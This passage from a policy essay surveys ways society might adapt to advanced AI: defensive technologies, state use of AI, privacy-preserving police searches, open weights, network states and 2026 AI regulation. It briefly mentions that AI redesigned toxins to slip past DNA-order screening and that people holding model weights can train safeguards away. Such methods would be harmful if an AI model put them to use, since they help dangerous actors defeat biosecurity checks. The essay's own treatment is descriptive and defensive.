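In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Jamie Bernardi and colleagues (2024) therefore look beyond repairs. They divide measures into those that avoid a harmful use of AI, those that defend against it and those that remedy the damage. If the threat is an attack on a power grid, vetting AI users might avoid it, better software might defend the grid, and spare transformers would shorten the blackout. Remedies work whatever method the attacker chose. For example, a hospital with a second blood-testing laboratory can keep running tests without knowing how criminals disabled the first.

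Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gives this approach a political purpose. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) he argues for defensive acceleration, which means developing technologies that favour defence, such as air filters, vaccines and secure software, faster than those that favour attack. He thinks people who are hard to attack need a powerful protector less. His examples are Switzerland and the South-East Asian highlands that James C. Scott studied, where mountains protected the inhabitants. If he is right, order depends less than Hobbes believed on a state that is stronger than everyone else.

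Buterin, a prominent advocate of decentralisation, later doubted that defences would always come fast enough. In a 2025 essay he suggested, as a last resort, requiring large AI computers to get weekly permission from three international bodies, which could then cut the world's available computing by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The permission would cover all machines or none, so that nobody could exempt a favoured country, but the proposal would still centralise the power to shut them down.

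In biology, some defences can be ready before a threat spreads, but others may not be. Researchers at Microsoft found that AI could redesign known toxins so that they often got past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. The researchers made good use of the adaptation buffer by warning suppliers before publishing, and in 2025 they reported that improved software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. But Britain approved its first Covid vaccine almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was exceptionally quick, and a new pathogen could do enormous harm in that time.

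Spare transformers and air filters give a ruler almost no new power over anyone, so this proposal threatens liberty the least of the six. Its weakness is that the people who must pay for the defences often don't suffer most of the damage when they are missing. If hackers use a company's insecure computers to attack a hospital, for example, the company may lose only a week's sales. Governments will therefore have to subsidise many defences or make them compulsory.

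### Equipping the state itself

Bullock and colleagues want the state to use advanced AI too, which would weaken the premise that private groups gain from it faster than governments do. Civil servants would supervise AI agents that read files and check the law, while people would still make the decisions that need moral judgement. Governments would also test new arrangements locally first, rehearse possible crises, and update competition law to deal with dominant AI companies. In one of his essays for FAI, Hammond writes that governments must make "painful concessions" over functions that AI has made obsolete. According to Gardels, Suleyman wants governments and critics to take part in building the technology from the start.

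The tax trials in Ghana and India suggest that how an agency is organised matters more than whether it has the newest model, so an agency that buys AI also has to decide who will act on the results.

Of the six proposals, this one gives rulers the most direct new power, and Bullock and colleagues recognise the danger. If a few people control the system that makes an agency's decisions, they control the agency. An AI model used in many departments could also repeat one harmful decision in all of them, whereas thousands of officials tend to make different mistakes. Nobody can punish an AI model as they could punish an official, so the law has to hold the organisation responsible for what its AI does.

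They hope AI will also give citizens more influence. One possibility is a "digital twin", a model of an individual citizen that could answer consultations or even vote for her. They suggest that a twin that was right 99 per cent of the time might reasonably stand in for her when she lacked the time or knowledge to take part. But among a million voters, that would mean 10,000 wrong votes. Random errors would mostly cancel out, but if the same company had trained all the twins and the errors all favoured one side, they would shift the margin by two percentage points, enough to decide many elections.

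A more reliable safeguard is to equip the institutions that restrain officials at the same time as the officials themselves. If a tax office gets AI and the tribunal that hears appeals doesn't, wrongly accused taxpayers will wait longer for their appeals to be decided. Courts, auditors and legislators need their own staff and systems, rather than ones supplied by the ministries they are supposed to check.

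### Policing with narrow tools

Hammond told the hosts of Center for Humane Technology's *The Narrow Path* that some kind of surveillance state is probably inevitable, though he wasn't saying whether this was good or bad. He sees the remaining question as what limits it will have. In 2020, Andrew Trask, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues proposed one kind of limit, "structured transparency", which lets someone learn a particular fact from a set of data without seeing the rest. A dog that sniffs luggage for explosives does something similar, since it can alert an officer to a bomb without revealing what else is in the bag.

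A bank robbery case shows how this could work for police. In 2010 the FBI was looking for men who had robbed a series of rural banks in the American south-west. For each of four banks, it obtained a list of the phones that had been nearby, about 150,000 numbers in all, and it searched for any that appeared on several lists. This helped catch the robbers, but it also showed the FBI where a great many innocent people had been.

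*Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum, 2014) presents a way to find the phone numbers that appear on several lists without revealing the others. Several agencies each scramble every number with a secret key, and the result is the same whatever order they go in. A phone on three lists therefore produces the same code three times. The agencies compare the codes and unscramble only the ones that match. Unscrambling requires every agency to take part, so if one of them is a court, the police can't read the lists without it.

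Similar tools are reaching the public. EU law requires member states to offer people a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Someone can use the wallet to prove she is over 18 without giving her name or date of birth.

These tools would help a state identify attackers, and so keep its lead over them, without watching everybody. They also weaken Suleyman and Bhaskar's claim that surveillance strict enough to prevent catastrophe must produce a dystopia. But there are several ways for them to fail:

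- Too many questions. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of people who fit a description, so 33 well-chosen questions are enough to single out one person among 8 billion.
- Wrong answers. In 2011 the Chicago Tribune found that when police dogs in the city's suburbs signalled drugs in a car, officers found drugs or related equipment only 44 per cent of the time.
- Bad questions. The method that finds a phone near three robbed banks would also find one that had been at three protests.

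The same cryptographic tools could be used to investigate a robbery or a protest, so the law has to limit what police may search for. It could require a judge's approval for each search, cap the number of searches, and make the police publish how many they carry out. A ruler who controls the judges can get around all of these limits. Narrow tools also work only when investigators know what they are looking for, so they couldn't replace Bostrom's preventive policing, which would require the authorities to notice kinds of plot that nobody had seen before.

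### Spreading AI widely

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that restricting AI would make society more fragile. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. This would give governments time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb many kinds of shocks instead of trying to predict and prevent one particular catastrophe.

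They object to nonproliferation for several reasons. Many organisations can already build capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would need drastic measures. Restriction would also leave everyone dependent on a few companies, and a flaw in one popular model would then affect all the businesses that used it. A model also can't reliably prevent misuse, because it rarely has enough context. A request for a persuasive email may come from a salesman or a fraudster, and the email provider is much better placed to tell them apart because it can see thousands of identical messages going out.

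Advocates of open weights argue that wide access to AI would give people comparable tools to resist a ruler or company that tried to dominate them. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that wide access would let large institutions with plenty of computing power keep small malicious actors in check. A company or government can run an open model on its own machines, so no supplier can read its data or cut it off, and independent researchers can study the model and find its faults. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence of danger to justify restricting open weights, but it recommended watching for such evidence.

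Slow adoption may weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument as well as support it. It gives society time only if attackers also adopt AI slowly, and criminals usually change their methods faster than hospitals do. Their point about fragility is stronger, because Hugging Face could use an open model to defend itself without anyone's permission.

The main difficulty is that a balance of power among many people can leave each of them open to attack by a group. If 1,000 people have equally good AI and each can fight off one attacker, five of them can still join forces and rob the others one at a time. The rest could easily stop the five, but most would wait for somebody else to take the risk, which is the problem Olson described. To solve it they need a common defence that everyone has to pay for, and that is already a large part of a state. Zuckerberg assumes such institutions exist, since his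 version of the balance relies on large ones to control small ones.

Equality helps even less against a pathogen, because owning a good model doesn't make anyone immune. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore suggest spreading technologies that favour defence and restricting those that favour attack and could cause a catastrophe. That rule is sensible, but a single general-purpose model has both kinds of capability, and people who have the weights can often train its safeguards away.

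One partial answer is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological weapons from the training data of some small models. The models did about as well on other subjects as unfiltered ones, and they resisted much more retraining meant to restore the missing knowledge than earlier safeguards had. They could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them in a prompt. It is also unclear whether the method would work for a much larger model that could figure out the missing steps itself.

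Distributing AI widely gives rulers less exclusive power than the other proposals that keep the state, though rulers would still have more computing power than their critics.

### Leaving the state

Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor, thinks something other than the state could do its work just as well. In *The Network State* (2022) he describes how an online community could become a country. People who share a moral purpose first organise online and learn to act together. They then buy land in many places, connect it through digital money and contracts, and persuade existing governments to recognise them diplomatically. Members choose their laws by joining and can leave if they dislike them.

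The threat of departure can restrain a ruler, as it did when peasants fled to the hills. It also makes redistribution difficult. Suppose a community has one member who earns 1,000 and 99 who earn 10 each, and it taxes everyone at 20 per cent. It collects 398. If the rich member moves to a community without taxes, the original community collects 198, and the remaining members must either about double their tax rate or accept about half the services.

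Hammond objects in his FAI essays that small jurisdictions competing for members would be easy to conquer. He expects those that survived to merge with their neighbours, adopt common laws and sign treaties with the rest. Suppose an invader has 100 soldiers and ten communities have 20 guards each. The invader could defeat each community separately, but together they would have 200 guards. To combine, they would have to agree on who commands, who pays and what happens to a member that refuses. In Hammond's view, such mergers would repeat the change from feudal lordships to nation states.

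Switzerland followed roughly this course. Its cantons began as separate communities allied for defence. In 1848, after a short civil war, they formed a federal state but kept their autonomy.

Experience so far suggests that such projects depend on the states around them. Próspera, a private town on the Honduran island of Roatán, made many of its own rules under a special law. Honduras repealed the law in 2022, and its supreme court declared such zones unconstitutional in 2024. The town's developer sought almost $11 billion from Honduras rather than independence. It brought the claim before an international tribunal, whose authority comes from treaties between states.

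### Can states still bind AI developers?

Most of these proposals need a government that can make AI companies act against their wishes. The European Union has the strongest general powers on paper. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

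According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November it had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. Three campaign groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, want the EU to be ready to move on from requests to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the law's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and ask for the staff and tools to check those declarations. Without such checks, the Commission could punish a company for a false answer only if it found out some other way.

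Illinois has passed a law that will require independent audits of AI developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers of the most advanced models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal*. Developers must assess catastrophic risks and protect employees who raise concerns. They must also report critical incidents to state officials within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027*. The annual audits don't start until 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, the first audits will cover models that can complete tasks roughly nine times as long as models could in December 2026.

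The federal government may be a bigger obstacle for Illinois than the companies are. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). A bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which covers most of what Illinois requires. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, now wants stricter state laws to survive, and her party will control the House of Representatives from January 2027. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026.

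The main federal measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, outside auditors, and a committee of independent directors to act on the findings. The accord has no formal means of enforcement, and Trump called it "morally binding". Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to set up the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. The directors' committees should also aim to meet by then.

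The deadlines make the accord easier to judge, since outsiders will be able to see who has missed them. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one, and it can leave the accord without breaking any law.

The American government can still use compulsory powers when it chooses. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies under existing consumer law, and Baker Botts expects it to demand documents and testimony from executives. The president's new Super Intelligence Force is considering whether existing liability law can hold companies responsible for harm. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer liability to licensing because good safety practice changes every year and few agencies can keep up. Liability works best when a company can afford to pay for the harm it causes, so it would be less effective at deterring a careless release that could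 lead to a pandemic.

Neither Europe nor Illinois can recall an open model. Both have ample legal authority over AI companies, but it is uncertain whether they can check what the companies tell them and whether other politicians will let them act.

Laws that bind developers also do little to restrain governments' own use of AI. The AI Act does restrict government use, and its bans on social scoring and on the indiscriminate collection of facial images already apply. But The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the EU has postponed its detailed rules for high-risk systems, including those used in policing, migration and courts, until 2 December 2027. Those rules will apply to the police sixteen months after the start of the Commission's new powers over AI companies.
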